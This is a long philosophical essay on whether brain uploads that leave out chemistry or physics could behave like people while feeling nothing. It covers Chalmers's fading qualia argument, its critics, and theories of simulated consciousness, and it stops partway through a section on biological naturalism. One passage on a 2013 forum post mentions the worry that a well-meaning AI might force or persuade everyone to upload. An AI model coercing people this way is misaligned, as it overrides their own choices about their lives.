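# Whether brain copies that leave out chemistry and physics could be unconscious replacements for people

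## What a brain copy is and how it could lack experience

Mind uploading is the idea of copying a person's mind from the brain onto a machine. In the most developed plan, whole brain emulation, engineers would scan a particular brain and use the scan to build a computer model meant to reproduce how that brain works at some chosen level of detail. The running copy of the person is called an upload, but no human upload exists.

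A brain does more than pass signals from neuron to neuron. Chemicals diffuse through it, its cells burn sugar, electric fields spread across it, and glia (the cells that are not neurons) respond to all this and influence it. Every practical plan for copying a brain leaves out some of this activity, on the assumption that the copy will work without it. The worry is that the copy might talk, remember and hold down a job as the person did, yet feel nothing.

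### Ways of uploading a brain

The philosopher David Chalmers (2014) distinguishes several procedures in *Mind Uploading*. One is destructive uploading, in which technicians freeze the brain, take it apart layer by layer, record the neurons and connections in each layer, and load the record into a model. Many people expect this procedure to come first.

Gradual uploading works on a living brain. A tiny device attaches itself to one neuron, learns to predict what that neuron does, and then takes over its function, perhaps by radio link to a computer outside the skull. The device repeats this with each neuron until none of the originals is left. Chalmers thinks this is the safest method, and his main argument that uploads would be conscious starts from it.

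Nondestructive uploading would leave the brain intact. The ideal version would need a scanner that can follow individual neurons and synapses from outside the head, and Chalmers saw no prospect of one soon. The last possibility is reconstruction from records, in which a very capable AI would use brain images, genetic material, video, letters and friends' testimony to recreate something close to the original mind.

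Reconstruction brings out a distinction that applies to all four. Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom drew it in *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a roadmap from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Suppose that a brain has a state x at each moment, receives inputs I and produces outputs O. Two rules then describe it:

x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and O(t) = g(x(t)).

The first rule gives the next state, and the second gives the behaviour. Another system *simulates* the brain if it starts from a matching state, receives the same inputs and produces the same outputs, within some tolerance. It *emulates* the brain only if its states can be paired one to one with the brain's so that its own rule for moving from state to state is also f. Real brains are noisy and probably chaotic, so no copy could match one exactly for long. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the copy's errors stay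 smaller than the brain's own noise.

A language model trained on somebody's diary is a simulation at best. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues point out in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) that such a model could imitate the writer's style and opinions, but would probably make something up if asked about a childhood memory that isn't in the diary. An emulation would either have the memory trace or report that it had none.

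Chalmers uses the related term "functional isomorph" for a system whose parts have the same causal relations to one another, to inputs and to outputs as the parts of the original, at a stated level of detail. Neither definition specifies what the copy is made of, so a functional isomorph of a brain could run on silicon. The definition leaves open whether it would have experiences.

### From tissue to running model

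Under the current plan for a scan-and-run copy, researchers first record the activity of as many neurons as they can while the animal is alive, because they need to know how the cells behave as well as how they connect. They then preserve the brain with chemicals, remove it, and cut it into sections often only tens of nanometres thick. An electron microscope images every section. Software lines up the images and traces each neuron's branches from one image to the next, and people correct its mistakes. This proofreading took 33 person-years for the first complete fruit fly brain, according to the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*.

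The result is a connectome, a map of which neurons connect to which. It can be written as a large table A, mostly zeros, in which the entry A_ij is the number of synapses from neuron j to neuron i. Complete connectomes at this resolution exist only for small animals. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that storing a human brain scanned at ten nanometres would take 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes).

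To simulate a brain from a table of its connections, the modeller has to add a rule for what a neuron does with its inputs. The usual choice is the "leaky integrate-and-fire" neuron, which adds up incoming signals, loses some of the total over time, and fires when the total crosses a threshold. The table doesn't include thresholds, delays or exact synaptic strengths, so the modeller takes them from other experiments, fits them to recorded activity, or guesses. The computer then updates the whole network in small time steps. A simulated body supplies sights and sounds and turns the network's output into movement. Where the model's activity or behaviour differs from the animal's, the researchers look for better data.

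### Choosing a level is choosing what to omit

At several points in this procedure somebody decides how fine the model should be. The level of detail is the size of the finest parts that a copy models one by one. Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels, each of which mostly adds something to the one before. Read the other way, the list shows what a builder gives up by stopping early. Six of the levels are enough to see the pattern:

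| Level | What the copy models | What the next level would have added |
|---|---|---|
| 2. Brain regions | Areas as modules, and the links between them | Populations of neurons and their average activity |
| 4. Spiking network | Individual neurons, their firing, the state of their synapses | Ion channels, currents, voltages, ion concentrations |
| 5. Electrophysiology | The electrical state of the cell membrane | Concentrations of neurotransmitters and of the chemicals of metabolism |
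| 6. Metabolome | Those concentrations, compartment by compartment | Proteins and the activity of genes |
| 7. Proteome | Protein concentrations and gene expression | How proteins fit together into working complexes |
| 10. Single molecules | The position and random behaviour of molecules | Quantum interactions |

The list has no separate level for glial cells or brain-wide electric fields, so a builder could go quite far down it and still leave them out.

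Experts at the 2007 Oxford workshop behind the roadmap mostly guessed that levels 4 to 6 would be enough, though two thought a coarser model might be enough and two thought the first emulations might need elements from levels 8 or 9. The poll was informal, and Zanichelli and colleagues list which biological details are necessary among the field's central open questions. Finer models need far more computing power, which is a reason to prefer coarser ones. The philosopher Eric Mandelbaum writes in *Everything and More* (2022) that if a copy has to match the brain molecule for molecule, the project is hopeless as engineering for a long time to come.

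The hope of stopping at a middle level depends on what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation. The exact currents in a computer's transistors don't affect the sums it computes, so a program can imitate an old computer without modelling its electrons. Turbulent fluids lack this separation, so predicting their large-scale flow requires simulating the small scales too. If brains are like computers in this respect, there is a level below which the details don't matter.

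Scale separation concerns the brain's dynamics and the behaviour they produce, so a detail that doesn't affect behaviour might still affect experience. The roadmap has separate success criteria for behaviour and experience. A "social role-fit emulation" can take over the person's place in life, and in the limiting case people who knew the person could not tell the emulation from the original. A "mind emulation" has subjective experiences of the same kind as the original brain would have had. Sandberg and Bostrom say that the relation between these criteria is not obvious, and they leave both aside.

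Later technical work has mostly set consciousness aside too. The interviewer in MIRI's *Randal Koene on Whole Brain Emulation* (2014) adopted the social criterion expressly to avoid the subject, and Zanichelli and colleagues put it outside their scope. This division of labour is reasonable, but it means that engineering forecasts of "successful" emulation are usually about function.

### Consciousness, zombies and unconscious copies

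A system is conscious, as the word is used here, if it has experiences, meaning that there is something it is like to be that system. Philosophers call this "phenomenal consciousness". Tasting coffee and having a headache are experiences, while a spoon presumably has none. Consciousness in this sense is different from intelligence and from the ability to say "I am conscious".

Chalmers explains why consciousness is hard to check for. Observers who knew everything about a system's physical structure could work out how it behaves, whether it is alive and whether it is intelligent, but they do not seem able to work out what, if anything, it feels. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Frank Jackson, a scientist named Mary has spent her life in a black-and-white room. She knows every physical fact about colour vision but still does not know what it is like to see red. There is also no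 "consciousness meter" that researchers could point at a mouse or a machine to find out whether it is conscious.

Chalmers divides the question "will I survive uploading?" into whether the upload will be conscious and whether it will be me. These questions are separate because a molecule-for-molecule twin would be as conscious as the original and still be somebody else. The physicist Mark Gubrud's objection is about the second question. He argues that taking a brain apart to copy it kills its owner.

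People often call uploads without experiences zombies, which is confusing because the word has a different meaning in academic philosophy. There, a zombie is an imaginary creature that is identical to a human being, atom for atom, but has no experiences. Philosophers use it to ask whether consciousness is something beyond the physical world. Many of them, and most scientists who consider the matter, think that such a creature could not exist. An unconscious copy also behaves like a person and has no experiences, but it differs physically from the original in almost every respect. It has circuits in place of cells, and no blood or neurotransmitters.

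Rejecting the first kind of zombie therefore does little to rule out the second. A materialist, who holds that the physical facts settle all the facts about the mind, has to accept that a perfect physical duplicate of a conscious person is conscious, but this implies nothing about a system with different physics. One can believe that an atom-for-atom duplicate of a stomach would digest food and still deny that a computer model of a stomach would. A computer model of a pocket calculator, however, does calculate. Much of the dispute over uploads is about whether experience is more like digestion or calculation.

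Whether someone is a materialist does not settle whether they think an upload would be conscious. Ned Block is a materialist, but he has also argued for what Mandelbaum calls the biological theory, on which the brain's particular machinery, including the interaction between its electrical and chemical signals, is essential to experience. Someone with Block's views can dismiss philosophers' zombies and still expect an upload to feel nothing. Chalmers is a property dualist, meaning that he takes consciousness to be a part of nature beyond the physical, yet he thinks that a good enough upload would be conscious.

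### Early statements of the worry

Chalmers nonetheless took the possibility seriously. He wrote that if all that remains of a person is an upload that cannot be conscious, then arguably the person does not exist at all, or has at best "a sort of zombified existence".

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had imagined something similar on a larger scale. His essay *Value is Fragile*, which is about artificial agents rather than brain copies, argues that a future could lose nearly all its worth if the goals shaping it lacked just one part of human values. One of his examples is an agent that has every human value except the valuing of subjective experience. The result is a "nonsentient optimizer" that makes real discoveries, but nobody is there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky admitted that he was not sure this was possible.

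In 2013 a post on the forum LessWrong used that passage as its epigraph and asked readers how sure they were that brain emulations would be conscious. Its author leaned towards yes, because "biological" seemed too fuzzy a category to be fundamentally important, but was not very sure and worried that the truth might be some third option no one had thought of. In the author's view, the doubt hardly mattered for a dying person, since probable survival is better than certain death, but it mattered much more if a well-meaning AI might one day decide that everyone would be better off uploaded and force or persuade them into it.

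Yudkowsky replied that he would be nearly certain, and would not bother to think about alternatives, if engineers verified that the emulated parts of synapses behaved like the biological ones to the limits of detection and the uploaded person reported no difference from the inside. Another commenter asked why the matching should stop at synapses rather than at a lower or higher level. Yudkowsky answered that he had offered a sufficient condition, not a necessary one. That is a fair answer, but it gives no guidance about a copy that models less.

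### Two ways for a copy to fail

A copy can fail visibly. Linssen and Koene (2025) warn in *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* that an upload may have lost memories if the tracing software misses synapses. Mandelbaum thinks there is a real danger that an upload may sit and do nothing if the model omits whatever produces desire. Such failures would be terrible for the person, but relatives and engineers could notice them, and the engineers could try to repair them.

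The other failure is a copy that seems perfect and feels nothing. What the copy lacks makes no difference to what it says or does, so ordinary testing finds no fault. The usual way of improving a product may make this failure more likely. Linssen and Koene define fidelity by how closely the copy's behaviour matches the original's, and propose that builders seek the highest fidelity their budget allows. They also note that the effects of some processes, such as cell metabolism and local blood flow, could be very hard to detect in behaviour without specific tests. A builder following their rule would save money by leaving those processes out, and the measured fidelity would not change even if experience depended on one of them.

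Both failures came up in a March 2026 dispute over a fruit fly. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, Michael Andregg (2026) announced that his company, Eon Systems, had connected a model of a fly's brain to a simulated body, with "91% behavior accuracy". He added that nobody knows what the fly's experience is. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* replied that the body's pre-programmed routines could make even a poor brain model look competent, and that successful uploading includes things that behaviour may not reveal. The first objection is that the demonstration might have hidden a failure that would otherwise be visible, while the second would apply even if the fly behaved flawlessly.

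There are three main views on whether a flawless copy could be unconscious. According to functionalism, consciousness depends on how a system is causally organised, not on what it is made of, so a copy with the right organisation would have experiences. Biological naturalists think some biological property is necessary for consciousness in our world, so a copy without that property would have no experiences. On the third view, the physical hardware matters whether or not it is alive. The best-known version is integrated information theory, which identifies consciousness with a system's intrinsic cause-effect structure, so the same copy might be conscious when run on one machine but not on another.

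## The case that the right organisation is enough

Functionalists define pain by the job it does. Injury causes it, and it makes people wince, complain and avoid whatever hurt them. Anything that did the same job in the same kind of system would also be a pain, whether the system was made of neurons or transistors. Computational functionalism is a narrower version, which holds that carrying out the right computations is enough for consciousness.

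Critics have often answered by imagining strange systems with a brain's organisation. Ned Block imagined the people of China organised like the neurons of a single brain, and John Searle imagined water pipes organised like one. They thought that surely no extra mind would appear. Chalmers (1995), in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia*, replies that it is just as strange for a hundred billion neurons to produce experience, and yet they do. In his later essay on uploading, he adds that nobody knows how a silicon system could be conscious, but nobody knows how a brain could be either, and he knows of no difference in principle that favours brains. This is a good reason not to rule out conscious machines, but it is weak evidence for them, since people could be ignorant about both kinds of system even if only one can be conscious.

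### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

Chalmers wanted an argument that did not depend on how people react to strange machines. He defended a principle of organisational invariance, which says that if a system is conscious, any system with the same functional organisation has exactly the same kinds of experience. The two systems must be in matching states at the time, because a sleeping twin does not share the experiences of a twin who is awake.

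The argument, which philosophers call the fading qualia argument ("qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as the look of red), goes like this:

1. A silicon functional isomorph of a conscious brain could exist.
2. Suppose that it has no experiences.
3. A series of small replacements leads from the brain to the isomorph, and none of them changes the organisation.
4. Somewhere in the series, then, experience either stops suddenly or fades away.
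5. Sudden loss is very implausible.
6. Fading is very implausible.
7. So the isomorph probably does have experiences, and they persist throughout the series.

Chalmers assumes step 1. If neurons do something that no computer can compute, no program could be an isomorph of a brain. The principle might still be true, because it is only about isomorphs, but it would not apply to any upload that runs as a program.

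Step 3 can be illustrated with a chip that replaces a single neuron. Small converters turn incoming electrical and chemical signals into digital ones, and the chip's output back into electrical and chemical signals. When a chip replaces the neighbouring neuron too, the two chips can connect digitally, without converters between them. As chips replace more neurons, the replaced region uses chemistry only at its edge, and by the end none of the chemistry is essential.

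If experience stopped suddenly, swapping one neuron would switch off everything a person saw, heard and felt, and swapping it back would switch it all on again. Chalmers says no known law of nature has jumps of this kind, and that any particular place for the jump would be arbitrary. His later version of the argument adds a regress. If replacing one component made experience vanish, engineers could instead replace that component in ten smaller pieces. Experience would then either fade over the ten replacements or vanish with one of them, and that piece could be divided in the same way, down to a tiny part of a cell.

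The fading option is harder to dismiss. Chalmers imagines Joe, whose brain is about half silicon. At a basketball game where the original person saw bright red and yellow uniforms, Joe perhaps sees faint pink and murky brown, and he hears the roar of the crowd as a distant rumble. But he is still a functional isomorph of the original person, so he exclaims over the colours and complains about the noise. If beliefs depend on how the brain functions, he also believes what he is saying. Joe would then be sane and attentive but wrong about nearly everything he is experiencing. Chalmers thinks this is very unlikely, because conscious people who are thinking clearly can generally tell what their experience is like. When experience fades in ordinary life, as when someone falls asleep, their abilities fade too.

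Searle had described a more frightening case, in which the patient realises he is going blind as silicon replaces his neurons. He wants to cry out, but hears his own voice calmly telling the doctors that he sees a red object. He understands his experience correctly but cannot report it. Chalmers answers that nothing in the patient's head could be having this horrified thought. The remaining neurons are doing exactly what they would have done without the replacement, and nobody supposes that the chips are having the thought.

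The remaining possibility is that consciousness persists. Chalmers concludes that consciousness is an organisational invariant, a property that any two systems share if they have the same causal organisation. He considers this the most plausible view but does not claim to have proved it. He also claims only that the laws of nature make organisation enough, so someone can accept his conclusion without thinking that experience and organisation are the same thing.

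Some consequences of this view are hard to believe. The series of replacements could use tiny people instead of chips, and those people could then take over one another's tasks until one clerk was doing all the work with notes on paper. Chalmers accepts that if the causal organisation survived, the whole arrangement would be conscious, although the clerk would not share its experiences.

### Switching between two circuits

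Even if Joe's case shows that an isomorph has experiences, the isomorph might see blue where the original person saw red. The paper's other thought experiment, "dancing qualia", is about this possibility.

Suppose a person sees red where a silicon copy with the same organisation sees blue, and the person's neurons are replaced with silicon in ten equal steps. Red and blue are too different for ten unnoticeable changes to lead from one to the other, so at least one step must make a difference large enough to notice. Surgeons install the silicon circuit for that step in the person's head as a backup, next to the neurons it duplicates, with a switch that selects which of the two is used. Each time the switch is flipped while the person looks at an apple, their experience changes, but they notice nothing because the rest of the brain receives the same signals either way.

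Chalmers finds this even less believable than the case of Joe, because the change is sudden, large and in plain view. The switch also counts against the idea of an isomorph with no experiences, because some step on the way to having none must take the person from vivid experience to something noticeably weaker.

He adds that the molecules in a living brain change constantly while its cells keep doing the same jobs. If such details could alter experience without altering function, everyone's experience might already be changing without anyone noticing. I think a biological naturalist could answer that a neuron is still a neuron when its molecules are replaced, just as the water in a glass is still water when other water molecules replace the ones in it.

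The switch leaves some small gaps. It can't connect two circuits that run at very different speeds, so it doesn't rule out that speed alone affects the character of experience. This could matter for uploads, which might run much faster or slower than brains. Chalmers replies that the test would work on a slowed-down version of the system, and that it would be arbitrary for speed to make a difference when nothing else could. He treats very slight colour shifts and shifts at the unattended edge of vision similarly.

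### Which omissions the argument covers

Chalmers says a perfect upload would duplicate the neurons and also the non-neural and subneural parts of the brain "to the extent that these are relevant". Similarly, he says in the 1995 paper that if glial cells play a real part in how the brain works, they belong to its organisation and the engineers have to replace them too.

For Chalmers, the relevant level of detail is one fine enough to determine everything the person is able and inclined to do. Suppose a builder leaves out a neuromodulator (a chemical that changes how neurons respond, such as dopamine), and as a result the copy never loses interest in anything. This copy is not a functional isomorph of the person, so the argument gives no reason to think either that it is conscious or that it isn't.

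If a builder instead leaves out something that makes no difference to what the person would do in any circumstances, the copy can still be an isomorph at the level Chalmers has in mind, and the argument applies to it. If the missing ingredient did matter to experience, removing it a little at a time would produce somebody like Joe. The argument therefore counts against a copy that behaves perfectly and feels nothing, but it relies on the claim that Joe's condition is too strange to take seriously, which is why critics have concentrated on Joe.

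### Whether Joe would notice

Block (2023), in *The Border between Seeing and Thinking*, agrees that sudden loss is implausible. Brains work through large groups of neurons, and he knows of no accepted model of any brain process in which destroying one neuron has massive effects. He also grants, for the sake of argument, that the silicon parts could do everything Chalmers's argument needs. But on his biological theory Joe is possible, because a person's experience could change a great deal without their judgements changing to match.

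Chalmers had said that Joe suffers from "no functional pathology". Block replies that this phrase has two meanings. In one sense nothing is wrong with Joe, because his parts have normal causal relations to one another. But an experience of pink also has the normal function of making people judge that they are seeing pink, and Joe's experience fails to do this. Block asks why this failure isn't a pathology. He charges Chalmers with begging the question, because counting only the causal relations assumes that function settles everything about experience, which is what the argument was supposed to show.

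Some patients who are paralysed on one side deny it. Asked to raise the paralysed arm, they say they are raising it while it lies still in plain sight. Chalmers had considered a similar disorder, in which blind people insist they can see, and replied that such patients are not fully rational, whereas Joe is. Block accepts that the paralysed patients are irrational in one way, since they try to walk and fall over. But he thinks experience and judgement can become disconnected without involving the parts of the mind that reason and decide, so Joe could reason as well as anybody and still be cut off from what he feels.

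The patients show that people's confident reports can fail to match their experience when something goes wrong in the brain. They don't show that a case like Joe's has ever happened, and the two sides disagree about whether something has gone wrong in Joe's brain.

The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel asks why Joe's reports should carry any weight. In *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge* (2010), he argued that if the signals reaching the front of the brain are exactly the same, it is not at all absurd for a real change in experience to go unnoticed. A reader replied that Chalmers thought such a case very odd, not contradictory, but if Schwitzgebel is right, it isn't odd either.

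The fuller version is in Schwitzgebel (2024), *An Objection to Chalmers's Fading Qualia Argument*. Chalmers is trying to persuade people who are undecided about whether the all-silicon isomorph is conscious. They don't trust the isomorph when it says "yes, I have vivid experiences", or they would not need an argument, but they do trust an ordinary human who says so. Joe is somewhere between the two, so they could extend to him either their trust in the human or their distrust of the isomorph. Chalmers needs them to trust Joe, and the general reliability of human introspection doesn't give them a reason to.

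Schwitzgebel also explains how Joe could be mistaken. He imagines that the brain has an introspection module, which detects experiences by checking other areas, such as the visual area for an experience of red. If silicon has replaced the visual area and produces no experience, the module still receives the same signal as before and registers red. He compares this to looking at a red tree through a device that turns the light green. Even someone with excellent eyesight would call the tree green. He acknowledges that real introspection is surely messier, but the point does not depend on there being a single module. In *AI and Consciousness* (2026), he argues more generally that the causes of the reports guarantee the same reports whether or not consciousness remains. He adds, following Rosa Cao, that probably only another neuron could match a real neuron so exactly.

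I find this the most damaging objection because it also takes away the evidence that an actual replacement would seem to provide. Chalmers predicted that a person with the switch in their head would report an unchanging red and become more convinced than ever that function settles experience. He also expected most people to stop doubting once their friends and relatives had silicon parts and behaved normally. He is probably right about what people would believe. But the engineers would have designed the parts to produce those reports, so people would give the same reports even if he were wrong about experience.

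Functionalists can use the same point in their favour. A comment on a forum post of the Mogensen paper discussed below, *How to resist the fading qualia argument*, observes that a brain and its simulation would form the same beliefs about their own experience, so it would be a surprising coincidence if only the brain were conscious. This reflects a worry about ordinary people. If the causes of my belief that I am conscious would have produced the same belief in an unconscious copy, my belief can seem true only by luck. Schwitzgebel's tree example suggests a reply. Someone who sees a green tree in normal light is not right by luck just because a trick device could have shown them the same image. Similarly, experience (or whatever constitutes it) may cause the belief in a normal brain, even if a substitute could cause it too.

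Schwitzgebel has a separate argument for some flexibility about which materials can support consciousness, and he does not conclude that it needs neurons. The observable universe has about a trillion galaxies, and it probably contains other species that communicate, cooperate and plan as richly as humans do. It would be suspiciously lucky if only humans were conscious, and the other species are unlikely to share human neurobiology in every detail, so consciousness probably doesn't require those exact details. This is a reasonable argument against the narrowest biological views, but it does not show that a silicon system could be conscious because, as Schwitzgebel points out, evolution might always produce organisms with some crucial feature that chips lack.

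### A loss with no definite point

Chalmers's argument resembles the puzzle of the heap. Taking one grain from a heap of sand always seems to leave a heap, so repeating the step seems to show that a single grain is a heap. Chalmers denies that he makes this mistake. He allows that there may be a continuum of cases between conscious and unconscious, but rejects the ones in the middle because of what they imply about Joe.

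Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, describes the middle of the series in a way that does not make Joe wrong about his experience. Suppose a particular experience is a particular pattern of activity across the whole brain, just as water is H₂O. As silicon replaces neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less and less clear that it is a pattern of *brain* activity. Mogensen compares this to a bronze statue of Aristotle that its admirers replace with gold, one speck at a time. At some stage there is no fact about whether the statue is a bronze of Aristotle, though it is definitely not a bronze of anybody else.

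On this account, it is indeterminate whether Joe has the original vivid experience, and he definitely has no other, such as seeing faint pink. Further along the series, he definitely has no experience. The isomorph at the end is still unconscious, but nobody who is definitely conscious is mistaken about their experience, so the principle about introspection still holds.

The account requires borderline cases of consciousness, but many philosophers, including Chalmers, feel that there can't be any, since a being is either having an experience or not. Mogensen replies that minds evolved gradually from single cells, which makes a sharp boundary hard to believe. He also points out that what counts as brain activity is obviously vague, so insisting that consciousness has a sharp boundary comes close to assuming that it isn't a kind of brain activity.

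Some philosophers think vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can know. On their view, there would be one neuron whose replacement ended the experience. Mogensen thinks this is less absurd than it sounds. If someone wrote a sentence about bright yellow socks again and again, pressing more lightly each time, the writing would get fainter, but the socks it described would not get any paler before the sentence disappeared. Perhaps what carries an experience can decay in the same way, while the world seems as bright as ever until the experience ends.

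He is less impressed by another defence of sudden loss, from Miguel Ángel Sebastián and Manolo Martínez. They let H stand for how vivid an experience is and L for the number of active neurons (on a scale that can go below zero), and suppose that

dH/dt = LH + H³ − H⁵.

While L is above −1/4, H can settle at a positive value. At L = −1/4 that value is about 0.71. If L drops any further, H can only settle at zero, so losing a tiny number of neurons eventually eliminates experience entirely. Mogensen objects that nobody has given a reason to think vividness obeys such an equation, and that H would still pass through every intermediate value as it fell to zero.

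A further difficulty arises if the surgeons replace all the visual neurons first. We would expect a biological theorist to say that Joe now hears the crowd but sees nothing, which would mean he has gone blind without noticing. To avoid this, Mogensen relies on holism, the view that the parts of a person's experience are conscious only because they belong to a conscious whole. On this view, Joe keeps the whole experience if the overall pattern still counts as brain activity and otherwise loses all of it, so he cannot lose his sight and go on hearing. People who are blind because of damage to the visual cortex differ from Joe because their overall pattern lacks visual information, which silicon still carries in his.

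Chalmers accepts holism himself, with some caveats, so he can't easily object. People who reject it often favour theories like Victor Lamme's, which hold that activity in a small region at the back of the brain can be conscious even when the person can't report it. If that is true, introspection can fail to match experience in healthy people, and Chalmers's complaint about Joe is no longer convincing. Mogensen allows that there may be a middle position.

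He has shown that a biological theory of consciousness can survive the argument, but he has not given a reason to believe one, and his own evidence does not favour one. The idea of a coherent brain-wide pattern comes from the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene, who sees no reason why a simulation of the relevant brain architecture would not be conscious.

### Simulated storms

Searle holds that brains cause consciousness through their particular biological powers. He argues that a computer simulation of a storm gets nothing wet, so there is no reason to expect a computer simulation of a brain to feel anything.

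Chalmers answers with a contrast like the one between digestion and calculation. Being a computer, unlike wetness, is an organisational invariant, and if consciousness is one too, a good enough simulation will have it. This is correct, but he relies on the replacement argument to show that consciousness is an organisational invariant. Anyone who agrees with Block about Joe can still hold that consciousness, like wetness, is not one.

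Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, think the objection confuses several relations a machine can have to a brain. A machine *externally simulates* a brain when an observer interprets the machine's states as standing for the brain's. A weather model simulates a storm in this sense, because people read certain numbers as pressures and wind speeds.

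A machine *implements* a computation when its physical states correspond to the computation's states and follow the same transitions. This must hold for all the inputs and disturbances that the computation covers, so finding a code that matches a recording of one run to the computation isn't enough.

A machine *intrinsically realises* a computation when it implements the computation and the physical states that correspond to the computational ones are the machine's own. Each of these states must be a real difference inside the machine that affects what it does and how it responds when somebody interferes with it. Without this requirement, someone could group the states of a complicated object however they liked and claim that it was computing a mind. A *duplicate* would also reproduce the brain's physical make-up. Kanai and Ma argue that if consciousness is computational at all, it requires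 intrinsic realisation, which is more than an external simulation provides but doesn't require a duplicate.

### Telling a machine from a lookup table

To use this idea, one needs a way of deciding which internal differences are real. Kanai and Ma's earlier proposal was to look at what a system would do next. Let x be a state, let w be any sequence of future inputs, and let δ*(x, w) be the state that the system reaches from x after receiving w. If o gives the output for each state, the future behaviour of x is

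b_x(w) = o(δ*(x, w)).

Two states x and y count as the same when b_x(w) = b_y(w) for every possible w.

Suppose a lamp has three internal states, A, B and C, and is dark in A and lit in B and C. At each moment, someone either presses its button or waits. Pressing moves the lamp from A to B, and from either B or C to A. Waiting leaves it in A if it is there, but swaps B and C. Whether the lamp starts in B or C, it stays lit until the next press and then goes dark. No sequence of inputs can distinguish B from C, so we can conclude without any interpretation that they count as one state and that the lamp is an ordinary two-state switch.

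The method compares only inputs and outputs, so it counts a machine as identical to a huge lookup table that lists the machine's output for every possible history of inputs. But many theories of consciousness refer to what happens inside, such as feedback loops or one part of the brain making information available to the others. Kanai and Ma therefore include the internal mechanism in the definition.

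Their example is a machine that stores two bits, x and y, and displays only x. At each step it receives an input bit u and updates itself by the rules

x(t+1) = y(t) and y(t+1) = x(t) ⊕ u(t),

where ⊕ gives 1 if exactly one of the two bits is 1, and otherwise gives 0. Start it with both bits at 0 and give it a single 1 followed by 0s. The last column shows the display if somebody reaches in at step 1 and sets y to 0:

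| Step | Input u | Display x | Hidden bit y | Display if y is set to 0 at step 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Left alone, the machine keeps passing the 1 back and forth between x and y. The interference wipes it out for good.

A lookup table with over two million entries could produce the same display for every input history up to twenty steps long. But on the enlarged definition, two systems match only if corresponding interventions on their internal parts have corresponding effects on their outputs and their other internal parts. The table fails this test because no part of it holds y, so there is nothing to set to 0. A table whose entries were physically organised to store and update x and y would pass, but it would no longer be just a lookup table.

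A harder case is a circuit with no loops that lays the steps out in a row, with a new pair of components for each step. Up to a fixed number of steps, it displays exactly what the original displays. But in the original, a single component serves as y at every step, so an experimenter can hold y at 0 with one intervention. In the circuit without loops, the experimenter would have to hold a different component at 0 at each step. If the organisation that matters includes a component that persists over time, these two circuits do not match either. Kanai and Ma leave open whether it does.

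Tim Maudlin questioned why it should matter what a machine *would* do if somebody interfered, when nobody does. He imagined a device whose backup machinery never moves during the run in question. Kanai and Ma reply that idle machinery doesn't count. In the two-bit machine, the component that would respond to interference is the one the machine reads and writes at every step.

For a brain B and a machine M the requirement is as follows. Let h translate B's states into M's, and let each intervention a on the brain have a counterpart a′ on the machine. Leaving inputs aside, for every state s,

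h(Δ_B^a(s)) = Δ_M^a′(h(s)),

where Δ gives the next state. Interfering with the brain and then translating has to give the same result as translating first and then interfering with the machine. Internal measurements have to correspond in the same way, and the states on both sides must be the systems' own.

Kanai and Ma then prove that if a conscious property Q depends only on this kind of organisation, and M realises the organisation of B, then Q(M) = Q(B). They acknowledge that this follows almost immediately from their definitions. The proof doesn't establish that consciousness depends only on this kind of organisation, and a biological naturalist can reject that condition without making a mistake. But the proof does show that "it's only a simulation" isn't a sufficient objection, because a machine can be a simulation from an observer's point of view and also realise the brain's organisation.

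No copy will match a brain exactly, so the argument has an approximate version. If the copy's organisation differs from the brain's by less than ε, and the difference in experience is never more than L times the difference in organisation, then the two experiences differ by less than Lε. Nobody knows L or how to measure either kind of difference. Kanai and Ma also have no rule for choosing the right level of detail. Integrated information theorists have one, which leads them to examine the physical hardware.

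Kanai and Ma want critics of simulated consciousness to name the structure that a simulation lacks. That is fair to ask of someone who only repeats the remark about storms. But the builder of an upload must also show that the copy realises the relevant organisation, because the result covers only copies that do. Kanai and Ma say that if metabolism, glia or electric fields turn out to be part of that organisation, a copy must reproduce them too.

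## The case that living chemistry is necessary

Kanai and Ma asked critics of simulated consciousness to say what a simulation lacks. Biological naturalists agree that a simulation lacks some biological property that consciousness needs in our world, but they disagree about which one. Some point to the way neurons signal to each other, some to electrical rhythms across the brain, and some to the work cells do to stay alive. Leaving something out of a copy could therefore be harmless on one of these views but leave the copy with no experiences on another.

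### Causal powers

John Searle, who named biological naturalism, thought brains cause consciousness much as stomachs digest food, through what their parts physically do. In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth sums up Searle's version as the claim that conscious states are higher-level properties of the brain's lower-level biology and do not reduce to it.

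In Searle's best-known thought experiment, the Chinese room, a man who knows no Chinese follows a rulebook that tells him which Chinese symbols to hand back when he receives others. People outside think they are writing to a Chinese speaker, but the man understands none of the messages. Searle concluded that following rules for handling symbols isn't enough to produce understanding, so no machine gets a mind just by running the right program. Functionalists usually reply that the man is only one part of the system, as a neuron is only one part of a brain.

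A related argument is that a physical process counts as handling symbols only if somebody interprets it that way. But whether a person is conscious doesn't depend on anybody's interpretation, so consciousness can't consist in handling symbols. Kanai and Ma's idea of intrinsic realisation offers an answer by tying a computation to differences that exist inside the machine whether or not anyone observes them.

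Searle's view implies that a copy is unconscious if all it does is run a program, however detailed. It does not imply that a copy needs neurons, because he allowed that an artificial system could be conscious if its causal powers matched the brain's. But he never identified those powers, so a builder couldn't use his view to work out which omission made a copy unconscious.

### Roles and realisers

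In *Can Only Meat Machines Be Conscious?* (2025), Ned Block distinguishes a role, which is a pattern of causes and effects, from its realiser, the physical mechanism that fills the role. Fragility is a role, because being fragile means breaking when hit. A wine glass and a dry biscuit are both fragile, but different physical structures make them so.

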